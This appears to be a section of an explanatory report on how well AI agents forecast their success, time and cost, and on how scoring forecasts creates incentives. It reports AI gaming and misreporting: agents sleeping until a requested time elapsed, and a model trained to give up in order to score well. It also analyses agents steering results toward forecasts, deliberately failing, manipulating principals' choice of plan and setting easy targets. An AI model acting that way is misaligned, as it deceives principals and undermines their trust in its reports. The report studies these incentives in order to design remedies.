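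Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in some models. They asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten discriminated between success and failure significantly better at the end than at the first step, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The wording of the question may explain part of the disagreement with Kaddour and colleagues, who told the estimating agent to look for signs of confusion in the run. That instruction could make any agent more doubtful.

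In another test, Kaddour and colleagues told the estimating agent to look for problems in the finished repair before estimating the probability that it worked. One of the failed repairs added a single line to an online book catalogue's code so that searches would return an extra identifier. An agent with the ordinary instructions gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting agent noticed that a later function would still drop the identifier and gave it 25%.

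Bug-hunting reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and success rates from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude, but it more than doubled the cost of an estimate, from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failed repairs and 11 on successful ones, so they became more pessimistic but were no better at separating the two. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failed repairs and 8 on successful ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. The larger drops on failed repairs may mean that these two models found real faults, though the differences could still be due to chance.

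Agreement between models may give false reassurance. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When they looked for bugs afterwards, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Overconfidence also appears on much simpler work. Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python exercises, which the models then attempted separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the exercises they would solve from those they would fail. Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the two apart. The other two families showed no such trend, so a principal can't assume that a more capable agent is a better judge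 of its own chances.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested newer models on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, such as configuring a server. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with freely available weights, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model estimated its chance of success after reading only the task description. The table shows the results on 100 tasks from the TBLite benchmark. The last column gives the Brier score for forecasting the model's average success rate on every task.

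| Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score of the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

None of the three models beat the constant forecast. Making that forecast requires knowing the average success rate in advance, but a principal who has kept records of similar work would have a fair idea of it.

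GLM-5.2's overconfidence was smaller than the 34 to 55 points that Kaddour and colleagues found, but its tasks were easier. A model that succeeds 73% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 27 points. On a harder benchmark of 89 tasks, the three models' success rates fell by more than their forecasts did, so their overconfidence rose to 15, 24 and 41 points.

### How long will it take?

Agents mostly overestimate how long their tasks will take, whereas people tend to underestimate (the planning fallacy). *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three leading agents, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 222 tasks that included exam questions, software projects, office work and automated research. Each agent forecast how many minutes it would need for each task, then did the task in a separate run without a time limit, so its forecast could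 not influence how long it worked.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times | 1.3 times too long |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times | 1.4 times too long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times | 3 times too long |

The typical error is the average factor by which a forecast missed in either direction. In the overall bias, forecasts that are too long offset those that are too short. Sol's bias is large and fairly steady, so a principal could correct its forecasts by dividing them by three. If Sol's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this would reduce its typical error from 3.8 to about 2.6. A similar correction would barely improve Fable's or Astra's forecasts, which are often far off in both directions.

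A model has no direct information about how fast it runs. Garikaparthi (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model's training data contain plenty of information about how long people take, but its prompt normally contains nothing about the speed of its hardware. The same 200 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) might take 4 seconds on one system and 20 on another. When Garikaparthi gave models 68 short tasks, GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's 3.6 times. They often predicted times on a human scale for work that took seconds. Two smaller models tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no clear relation to the actual times.

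These models also had trouble predicting which of two tasks would take longer. Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 picked the longer task in only two. On six longer jobs that required tools, such as building a web page or debugging a project, the models' estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten.

The newer agents seem to account for working faster than people. In a preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 estimated that it would work about four times as fast as a skilled professional, and Sol estimated about three times as fast. Sol apparently still underestimated its speed.

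An agent that forecasts badly can still be good at working for a requested time. In a second experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents to work on each task "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Astra was typically off by a factor of 1.18, compared with 2.9 for its forecasts. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Fable worked only about twice as long, while Astra worked 12 times as long.

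Agents that finished on time had not always worked until the end. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished a practical task on time. Near the end, it was still making progress in 11 runs and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol did the same in 3 of 13 such runs. If the cloud-bill agent forecasts that the move will take nine days and it takes exactly nine, the agent may have forecast well or may have sat idle for several days. The principal would need the log to tell which.

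The log is also the right source for a run's actual duration. The agents usually gave close estimates of how long a finished run had taken if they could see timestamps in their transcripts. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.4, and the errors of the other two agents rose to a factor of about 2.6. An agent could similarly misjudge the duration after two weeks if its software has discarded its older text.

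### How much will it cost?

Providers usually charge for a model by the token, so token use largely determines what an agent costs to run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents inspected each task and predicted their token use before starting. They systematically underestimated both how many tokens they would read and how many they would write. Making the predictions also used tokens.

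In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for ranges instead of single figures. They recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time. At every turn, the model output either a range for the resources it still needed or a statement that it could no longer finish. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse in which the model also forecast spending, time and storage space.

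All five models underestimated more often than they overestimated on all four kinds of task. Even the best model's ranges contained the true figure only 44% of the time on software repairs, 37% on searches, 46% on puzzles and 50% in the warehouse. The models that did the tasks best weren't reliably the best at forecasting. On searches, for example, Opus succeeded most often, but Sonnet 4.6 gave better ranges.

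In the studies, agents overestimated how long tasks would take and underestimated how many tokens they would use. The studies used different models and tasks, but the same agent could make both errors. Its token forecast may be too low because it doesn't foresee failed attempts and extra reading. Its time forecast can still be too high if it assumes that each step takes as long as it would take a person. A principal should therefore correct time and cost forecasts separately.

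The models also predicted failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, Lin and colleagues found the forecasts useful, because stopping a run the first time the model predicted failure would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. The overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

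In the warehouse, assuming that spending would continue at the same average rate was often as accurate as the models' own spending forecasts. The models did better than extrapolation at forecasting storage space, especially early on. The cloud agent's principal could extrapolate spending in the same way halfway through the two weeks. If the agent has already spent $1,000, it would spend $2,000 in total at that rate, so its forecast of $900 to $1,700 looks too low, whatever the agent now expects.

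The wording of the request might also improve forecasts. The instructions in *TokenCast* (2026), a study of token forecasting, remind the forecaster that a run may still require investigating a failure, revising work and running checks. A principal could ask the agent to list such extra work before giving a range, as the bug-hunting instructions told agents to look for faults before giving a probability.

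### Training an agent to forecast

Training can improve an agent's forecasts. Ge and colleagues trained models to copy successful runs that included a forecast before each action, then trained them further on their own attempts. In this second stage, the agent receives the reward or penalty described earlier when it trusts a forecast about a software test, and a small penalty when it abstains. The training software then compares steps in which the agent made the same forecast during parallel attempts at the task, and reinforces those that led to more reward than average. A separate part of the training adjusts the forecast itself towards the actual result.

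The sizes of the reward and penalty determine how sure the agent should be before it trusts a forecast. Call the reward *a*, the penalty *c* and the probability that the forecast is correct *q*. On average, trusting the forecast brings

*qa* − (1 − *q*)*c*

This is positive only if *q* is greater than *c* ÷ (*a* + *c*). To put the threshold at a target accuracy *t*, the trainer sets the penalty to *a* × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). In their main experiments, Ge and colleagues used a reward of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.0625, so the threshold was 0.0625 ÷ 0.1125, or about 56%.

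The penalty for abstaining lowers how sure an agent must be before it should trust its forecast. With a penalty *k*, trusting is better than abstaining if *q* is greater than (*c* − *k*) ÷ (*a* + *c*). The penalty was 0.02, which puts the threshold at about 38%. An agent that is 45% sure should therefore trust its forecast, because it expects to lose 0.012 by trusting and 0.02 by abstaining. Ge and colleagues wanted this effect because the models had copied runs that abstained before every test, and the penalty moved them away from doing the same. A principal who wants an agent to commit only when it is at least 80% sure should not penalize it for abstaining.

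A principal also learns less from a choice to trust or abstain than from a probability, since an agent that is 60% sure and one that is 99% sure both choose to trust. The choice suits training because the agent makes it at every step and a program can score it immediately.

As the largest model's share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69%, the agent trusted its forecasts about twice as often, and the accuracy of the trusted ones rose above the 56% threshold. The agent chose its own commands, so some of the improvement may have come from running tests with more predictable results. But the forecasts were good enough to guide its actions. In a further experiment, whenever the agent abstained or predicted a failure, it drafted three alternative actions and carried out the one with the best forecast. This raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on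 model size.

At each step, Hathidara's agent forecast the result of the whole task, which is closer to what a principal needs. In the live tests, the agent was a 7-billion-parameter model that did household tasks in a simulated home, and its reward included a Brier score for each forecast. Training cut the average gap between its stated probabilities and its success rate from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Its success rate hardly changed.

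Much of that improvement came from the agent learning that it usually failed. Failed runs lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to runs that succeeded. The agent's average forecast of success was 47.5% before training and between 8% and 16% after. The trained agents had Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054, but always forecasting 5.7% would have scored 0.054.

The agent learned more than its average success rate. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. It became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, and could do so from the first step. It did not become detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though Hathidara found some improvement in this in a set of text adventure games. The trained agent could therefore help a principal decide which jobs to assign,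 but would help less in deciding whether to stop a job already under way.

Forecasting skill also transfers poorly between kinds of work. Lin and colleagues trained small models to forecast token use on either puzzles or searches, then tested them on the other task. The models scored only 17% to 36% as high there as on the task they were trained on. A cloud agent trained to make good forecasts about server moves might need new training before its forecasts about a marketing campaign were useful.

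### Correcting forecasts from the agent's record

Most principals can't retrain an agent, but they can correct its forecasts. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to past forecasts and results, then uses it to convert each new probability into a more realistic one. When Kaddour and colleagues applied this to the estimates GPT made after the work, the average gap between probabilities and success rates fell to 1 percentage point, compared with 30 points for the bug-hunting instructions. The improvement will probably be smaller on new tasks, because a curve fitted to few results also reflects the luck in them.

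The correction can't improve discrimination, because it doesn't change the order of the forecasts. GPT's estimates barely separated good repairs from bad ones, so correcting them would move most of them close to its average success rate of 35%. That is still useful to a principal who would otherwise have expected 73%.

When the record is short, the principal can do the correction by hand. If the cloud agent has made fifty forecasts at 80% and thirty came true, the principal can read its next 80% as about 60%. If only five of ten came true, reading 80% as 50% would give too much weight to chance. The principal can instead add ten imaginary forecasts that fit the agent's claim, eight of them correct. This gives 13 out of 20, or 65%, and the imaginary forecasts matter less as the real record grows.

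The principal could instead show the agent its record and let it adjust. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in sequence. A model earned $1 for completing an accepted contract, lost $1 for failing it, and received nothing for declining. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, and the model could see its earlier results. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

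Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing. All the models were still overconfident after nine contracts. Those that earned more did so mainly by declining more work, and they improved little at telling which tasks they could do.

The agents' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so they accepted bad contracts because those probabilities were too high. A principal would avoid much of this problem by correcting the probabilities before deciding which work to assign. But an agent that knows about the correction might change the probabilities it states. A later section discusses agents that understate their chances of success on purpose.

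### From minutes to weeks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that last minutes or hours and have an automatic test of success. In *AgentTime*, the median task took the agents between 6 and 13 minutes when they had no time limit. The warehouse simulation covered 24 weeks, but the model completed it in 12 turns. None of the three studies of success forecasts tested the leading models of late 2026.

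A two-week job depends more on other people. The cloud agent may overestimate how long it needs to write a migration script but underestimate how long the database team will take to reply. If waiting takes up most of the two weeks, its forecasts could be too short, as people's usually are.

A long job also has more stages that can fail. If each of five stages has a 90% chance of success and they fail independently, the whole job has a 59% chance. An agent could judge each stage correctly and still be badly overconfident if it gave the whole job a 90% chance too. No study here tested whether agents combine such probabilities correctly over weeks of work. A principal can check this by asking for forecasts for each stage and for the whole job.

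It is also unclear how well agents forecast results that no program can grade, such as whether a report will satisfy a client. The principal could name a person to judge the result and write down the standard in advance, but judges may disagree, which adds error to the score. None of these studies followed an agent through months of check-ins in which its forecasts affected whether it could continue. Until someone does this, a principal could record an agent's forecasts for the first few periods without relying on them, and use the results to make the first corrections.

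## Can scoring tempt an agent to make its forecasts come true?

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't affect the outcome, but the cloud-bill agent forecasts the results of its own work. If its principal rewards accurate forecasts, the agent can earn the reward either by predicting well or by making its predictions come true.

Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of meeting its savings target if it does its best. An honest forecast of 70% then has an expected Brier score of

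0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

The agent could instead forecast a 0% chance of success and leave the old servers running. It would be sure to miss the target and get a perfect Brier score of 0, so an agent scored only on its forecasts would do best by not working.

The principal can prevent this by adding a reward for success. Let w be that reward, in the same units as the Brier score. An agent that works and forecasts honestly expects 0.7w − 0.21, while one that fails on purpose gets 0, so work pays only if w is above 0.3. For any other chance of success p, work pays if

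pw − p(1 − p) > 0, which means w > 1 − p

Partial effort is never the best choice. If the agent lowers its chance of success to s and honestly forecasts s, its expected reward is s² − (1 − w)s. This curve bends upwards, so its highest point is always at one end, either certain failure or full effort.

Harder jobs need a larger reward, and the logarithmic score needs a larger one than the Brier score.

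| Chance of success with full effort | Reward needed with the Brier score | Reward needed with the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 3.25 |

With the Brier score, a reward of 1 is enough for every job. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves this and shows that some fixed reward is also enough with any other proper rule that limits its penalties. With the logarithmic score, no fixed reward is enough, because the amount needed grows without limit as the chance of success approaches zero.

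### Models that learned to give up

Language models can learn to fail in this way during training. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer. When the reward was only a Brier or logarithmic score, one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, almost stopped giving correct answers. On the easy problems in BigMath, a set of mathematics questions, it got 95% right after training that rewarded only correct answers, but 0.03% when the reward was only the Brier score. Some of the rewards led the model to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

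Tan and colleagues also tried combining the Brier score with a reward for correct answers. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions about a set of text passages. For some questions, the researchers had removed passages that the model needed.

| Difficulty | Correct answers only | Brier score, success reward of 1 | Brier score, success reward of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
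| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

With a reward of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will give up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. Accuracy did fall by the largest proportion on hard questions, but the formula fitted the results less well on two sets of mathematics problems. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost zero even on easy problems, which the model could otherwise solve 53% of the time. On BigMath, accuracy hardly changed even on hard problems, where it was only 32%. Those averages may combine problems that the model nearly always solves with ones that it almost never does, and giving up on the latter barely lowers accuracy.

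Scoring forecasts seems to do little harm if the reward for success is large enough. Damani and colleagues trained a larger model on similar questions about passages, giving it a reward of 1 for each correct answer and also scoring its stated confidence. It answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.0% when it was trained on correctness alone. Scoring confidence also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3.

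None of these experiments showed an agent steering a long job to match its own forecast. The models answered short questions and learned, over many rounds of training, to give up. Hathidara's household agent, described in the previous section, also had a Brier score in its reward, and its success rate hardly changed. GPT-6 Astra sometimes slept until a requested time was up, which is closer to steering, but the researchers had told it to work for that long.

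### Steering results towards a forecast

An agent can also improve its score with smaller adjustments. The cloud agent gave an 80% range of $900 to $1,700 for its own spending. If it had spent only $850 by the last day, it could waste $50 to avoid a penalty of 500 points under the interval score. If it had spent $1,690, it could avoid a penalty by skipping a final test that costs $30.

The interval score, where lower is better, can even discourage good results. Suppose the agent forecasts that the bill will fall by 6% to 10%. A fall of 10% would score 4, the width of the range, but a fall of 12% would score 24. A one-sided forecast such as "at least 8%" avoids this problem because extra savings can't make it wrong, but it can encourage an agent to set its target too low, as the next section discusses.

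Some steering is welcome. If the agent forecasts no long outage and then checks the backups twice to prevent one, the principal gets what they wanted. Steering does harm when the agent has forecast something bad, or when making the forecast come true worsens something that nobody scores.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied forecasters who can affect the outcome and worked out which proper scoring rules never give them a reason to do something the principal wouldn't want. This protection is expensive when there are many forecasters. With ten, the principal may have to pay on the order of ten times as much as without it, presumably because each forecaster needs a large enough stake in success. A principal who asks a team of agents to forecast a shared deadline could face the same problem.

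### Forecasts that change what other people do

A performative forecast influences its own outcome, and it can do so even if the forecaster does nothing more. Suppose the cloud agent forecasts only a 40% chance that the database team will approve the move by Wednesday. The principal reads this and calls the team, which approves the move on Tuesday. The forecast was useful because it prompted the call, but the call also led to the approval that gives the forecast a poor score.

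*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a forecast that pulls the true probability towards itself. Suppose an event has an 87.5% chance of happening, and the forecast closes a fifth of the gap between that chance and the stated probability. An honest forecast leaves the chance unchanged and has an expected Brier score of 0.109. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 90% and has a lower, and so better, expected score of 0.100. The forecaster therefore does better by claiming to be certain. For events with a chance below 50%, the same effect leads the forecaster to state too low a probability.

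Chan also considers the opposite case, in which a very confident forecast pushes the probability towards 50%. For example, voters may stay at home if their candidate seems sure to win. An honest forecast doesn't earn the best expected score in this case either, unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. One remedy would be to pay the forecaster a fixed amount and impose a penalty if an audit finds a false report. But Chan says it is unclear how to penalise an AI system in this way, and that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible to an auditor as the true probability.

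When a forecast changes the outcome, it is also less obvious what counts as an honest forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. They imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once readers had reacted. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the honest forecast that makes a run unlikely over the one that makes it likely.

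In general, the forecast with the best expected score isn't exactly a fixed point. How far it can be from the resulting probability depends on three things:

- how strongly the forecast affects the outcome;
- how much the expected score improves when the outcome becomes more predictable;
- how heavily the rule penalises a misstatement.

For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the penalty outweighs the gain for all but small errors, and the principal can choose how small. The principal has to know a limit on the forecast's influence, and the stakes become extreme. Suppose raising the forecast by one percentage point can shift the true probability by up to one point, and the principal wants errors no larger than one point. Accuracy would then matter about 4,000 times as much near 67% as near 50%. They also prove that the stakes vary enormously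 under every rule with this guarantee.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the principal likes. A forecast can shift the probabilities in more than one direction, and no rule keeps the penalty large enough, relative to the gain, in every direction. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes and the Brier score. On average, the best-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by a distance of 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The simulations used simple formulas for the effect of the forecast, so they give only a rough idea of the error in real cases.

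Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues give the example of Covid-19. A forecast of many infections leads the government to impose social distancing, which keeps infections low. A forecast of few infections leads the government to do nothing, and infections rise. In a simplified version of this example, every possible forecast is wrong.

A conditional forecast solves this problem by stating what will follow if someone takes a named action or a named event occurs. The forecaster can correctly predict few infections if the government acts and many if it doesn't. The cloud agent could forecast a 90% chance of approval by Wednesday if the principal calls the database team, and a 40% chance otherwise. Boeken and colleagues show that the conditions must cover every way in which the forecast could affect the outcome. For example, the 40% may be wrong if the principal never calls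 but the database team reads the forecast and hurries because of it.

### Why a predictable plan can score better than a good one

Conditional forecasts help the principal choose between plans, but they also let the agent influence the choice. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, and the example applies easily to the cloud bill. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of meeting the savings target and plan B has a 25% chance. If the agent says so, the principal chooses A, and the agent's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the agent claims A has only a 20% chance, the principal chooses B, and the agent's expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie about plan A because the principal never tries it.

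An agent that chooses its own plans has the same incentive and doesn't need to lie. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an extreme case in which the best action has many equally likely results, while another action is certain to lead to a bad one. An expert rewarded only by the Brier score will always recommend the bad action.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the principal always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single expert leads the principal to the best action (Hudson, 2024, *Joint Scoring Rules*).

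The principal can restore honesty by sometimes choosing at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, propose giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by the chosen option's chance. If the principal follows the better-looking plan 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time, the score for a forecast about the less likely plan is multiplied by 20 when the principal picks it. On average, the forecasts about both plans then carry equal weight, so the agent can't gain by influencing the choice. They also prove that if any option has no chance of being chosen, no scoring rule can make the agent strictly prefer honesty about every option.

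But few principals would agree to carry out, even one time in 20, a plan they expect to damage the firm's systems. They could reduce the chance to 1%, but the multiplier would then be 100, and a single unlucky forecast could dominate the agent's record for years. Choosing at random does little harm when the choice is minor, such as which of two safe test batches to move first.

Boeken and colleagues prove a more general impossibility result. Even if a forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take, which is the favourable case for conditional forecasts, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees honesty for every way people might respond. For example, if people chose the hard-to-predict option whenever the forecast was close to correct, the forecaster would do better by misreporting, even about the option people end up taking. A principal who always picks the plan with the best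 forecast behaves more predictably than that, so the remedies below may still work.

Hudson tested the effect in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated principal used a model's forecasts to choose an action, and training raised the model's score partly by influencing that choice. The model's forecasts became more accurate for the actions the principal chose, but its accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then declined. The principal's benefit stopped rising earlier, and at a lower level, than with a training method that removed the incentive to influence the choice.

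The training in this experiment directly rewarded influence over the principal, which a developer would probably try to avoid. But Hudson lists other ways the same behaviour could develop. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or it might learn from historical data and later be able to affect events. Selection could also produce the behaviour, because a principal who renews the agents with the best forecasting scores may end up keeping those that choose predictable work, even if nobody trained them to.

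### What a principal can do

The simplest remedy is to keep forecasting scores out of the agent's reward. The principal can still use the scores to correct the agent's forecasts, as the previous section described. But the agent then has less reason to forecast carefully, and some incentive to make its forecasts come true remains. If the agent knows that good scores help to keep it running, they are still part of its reward. The developer may also have rewarded accurate forecasts during training.

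A principal who does reward accuracy should give results much more weight. Boeken and colleagues study a principal who relies on the agent's forecasts to choose a plan, and they score both results and accuracy from 0 to 1. They show that if accuracy has a smaller weight than the gap in expected results between any two plans, the agent gets its highest expected reward by leading the principal to the best plan and forecasting its outcome honestly. This again assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of plan.

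The principal may not know how large the gap is, but the weight on accuracy limits the damage. If that weight is 0.05, the agent can't gain more than 0.05 from better forecasts, so it has no reason to prefer a plan that lowers expected results by more than that.

Another approach is to build the forecast into the reward for results. In one of the rules that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, the expert states the result it expects, and its reward is

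stated result × actual result − (stated result)² ÷ 2

If the cloud agent expects to cut the bill by 8% and says so, its expected reward is 8 × 8 − 32 = 32. If it says 6% or 10% instead, its expected reward is only 30. A plan with an expected saving of 5% would bring at most 12.5. The agent therefore does best by choosing the plan with the highest expected saving and stating that figure. Extra savings always raise its reward, which isn't true under the interval score. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare such rules to selling the expert shares in the project at rising prices. The expert keeps buying until the next share costs more than the expert expects it to pay.

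However, the agent has a reason to be honest only about its average result. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule can also reward honesty about other details, like the chance of a particular outcome, without distorting the agent's recommendation. The principal must also express everything that matters as a single number. If that number counts only savings, the agent has no reason to avoid outages.

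Comparing an agent with a baseline is a good way to judge its skill, but rewarding it for beating the baseline can encourage it to fail on purpose. If the baseline also gives the savings target a 70% chance, an agent that works and forecasts honestly will only tie with it on average. An agent that forecasts 0% and deliberately fails will beat it by 0.49. The success reward would then have to be above 0.7, instead of 0.3, to make work worthwhile. Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a similar conclusion about projects with several experts, warning against letting any expert "short-sell" shares in the project, which means profiting if it goes badly.

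For small jobs an agent repeats many times, the principal can remove the advantage of predictable outcomes. Boeken and colleagues use results from repeated cases to estimate how much of the expected Brier score comes from the event's unpredictability, then subtract that part. An honest agent then averages zero whether its jobs are risky or safe, and so does an agent that forecasts failure and fails. Failing on purpose no longer brings an advantage, so even a small reward for success makes effort worthwhile. But the method needs at least two comparable cases of each kind, so it can't score a single two-week project.

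The principal can also ask a second model, which doesn't do the work, to read the plan and the log and give its own probabilities. The second model couldn't fail the task on purpose to improve its score, and the acting agent would have no forecasting score to protect. Damani and colleagues compared their method, in which a model judges its own answers, with a separate model that estimated whether another model's answers were correct. On questions similar to those in training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7 percentage points for the separate model and 3 for the model that judged its own answers. On unfamiliar tasks, the gaps were 24 and 21 points. The separate model was only slightly worse, but the researchers had to train and run two large models. A separate forecaster may also not know what the agent intends to do next.

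Even a forecaster that doesn't act can influence the principal's choice of plan. Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by how much it beats the other. If one of them persuades the principal to choose a more predictable plan, the other's accuracy improves just as much, so neither gains. Hudson proves that two forecasters with the same information will then lead the principal to the best plan, as long as the principal relies on the more favourable forecast for each plan. In the simulation, training forecasters this way prevented the manipulation and removed it from models that had already learned it. The method wouldn't work if one of the forecasters were the acting agent, because the agent could secretly decide to fail and beat its rival by predicting the failure.

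An easier check is to have the agent also forecast some outcomes it can't easily control. The cloud agent could forecast how many support requests the firm will receive, or whether another team will meet its own deadline. If its forecasts are almost perfect for its own results but mediocre for everything else, the principal should look in the log for actions that served only to move a scored figure, such as spending money on the last day. The gap alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because an agent normally knows more about its own work than about other people's. But agents in tests were usually overconfident about their own work, so near-perfect forecasts of difficult jobs would be surprising.

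## Will a scored agent set itself easy targets?

An agent can protect its score before the work starts by promising little. Suppose the cloud agent thinks that any cut in the bill between 5% and 15% is equally likely. It then sees a 70% chance of cutting the bill by at least 8%, as it forecast, but is certain of cutting it by at least 5%. If the principal penalises it for falling short of whatever figure it states, the agent does best to state 5% or less. The bill fell by 6%, so the agent would have beaten a 5% target with the same work.

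The agent could also add items it is almost certain to get right. Its three yes-or-no forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.18. If it had added seven forecasts at 99%, such as "the billing website is online on Friday", and all seven had come true, the mean would have fallen to 0.05. A proper scoring rule rewards an honest answer to each question, but it gives the agent no reason to choose difficult questions.

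Vague wording would protect the agent too, as it protected psychologists whose registered plans were too loose to contradict.

The agent can do these things only if it chooses what the principal will judge. The principal can instead write the questions and keep them the same at every check-in. For example, the principal could ask the cloud agent how likely it is to cut the bill by at least 6%, 8% and 12%. The agent's honest answers would be 90%, 70% and 30%, and it couldn't improve its score by choosing easier targets. If the agent adds its own items, the principal can score them separately and count any vague ones as misses.

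### Why one number can't be both a forecast and a target

What an agent forecasts often differs from the target it aims for. The cloud agent's middle estimate is a cut of 10%, which it is as likely to exceed as to miss. If the finance department wants a saving it can safely spend in advance, 6% is a better target, because the agent has a 90% chance of reaching it. If the principal wants to push the agent to look for less obvious savings, a target of 13% might help, even though the agent would probably miss it.

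An agent could honestly give any of these figures, depending on the question. But if the principal asks for a single figure and penalises misses, the agent has a reason to give a low one, and the principal no longer knows what the agent expects.

Other people may rely on an understated forecast. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, describes a sales manager at a large drinks company who greatly underpredicted demand in order to beat the prediction easily. The company's operations managers believed the prediction, and the whole region ran out of its main product during a holiday season. In the cloud example, an agent that understates its savings might lead the firm to cancel a project it could have afforded.

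### A bonus for ambitious targets

Soviet planners had this problem with factories. Managers knew much more than the planners about what their factories could produce, and they had good reason to argue for low targets. In 1971, the Soviet Union began to introduce a bonus that depended on both the target and the output. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out what target a factory would choose under this scheme.

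The planners first proposed a target and a bonus for meeting it. The factory could then choose a higher or lower target, and its bonus changed according to three rates:

- it rose by *b* for each unit added to the target;
- it rose by *a* for each unit produced above the target;
- it fell by *c* for each unit short of the target.

The scheme works only if *a* is less than *b* and *b* is less than *c*. A factory then earns more for a unit it promised than for one it didn't, but loses more by failing to produce a promised unit than it gained by promising it. If it knows exactly what it will produce, it does best to state that amount.

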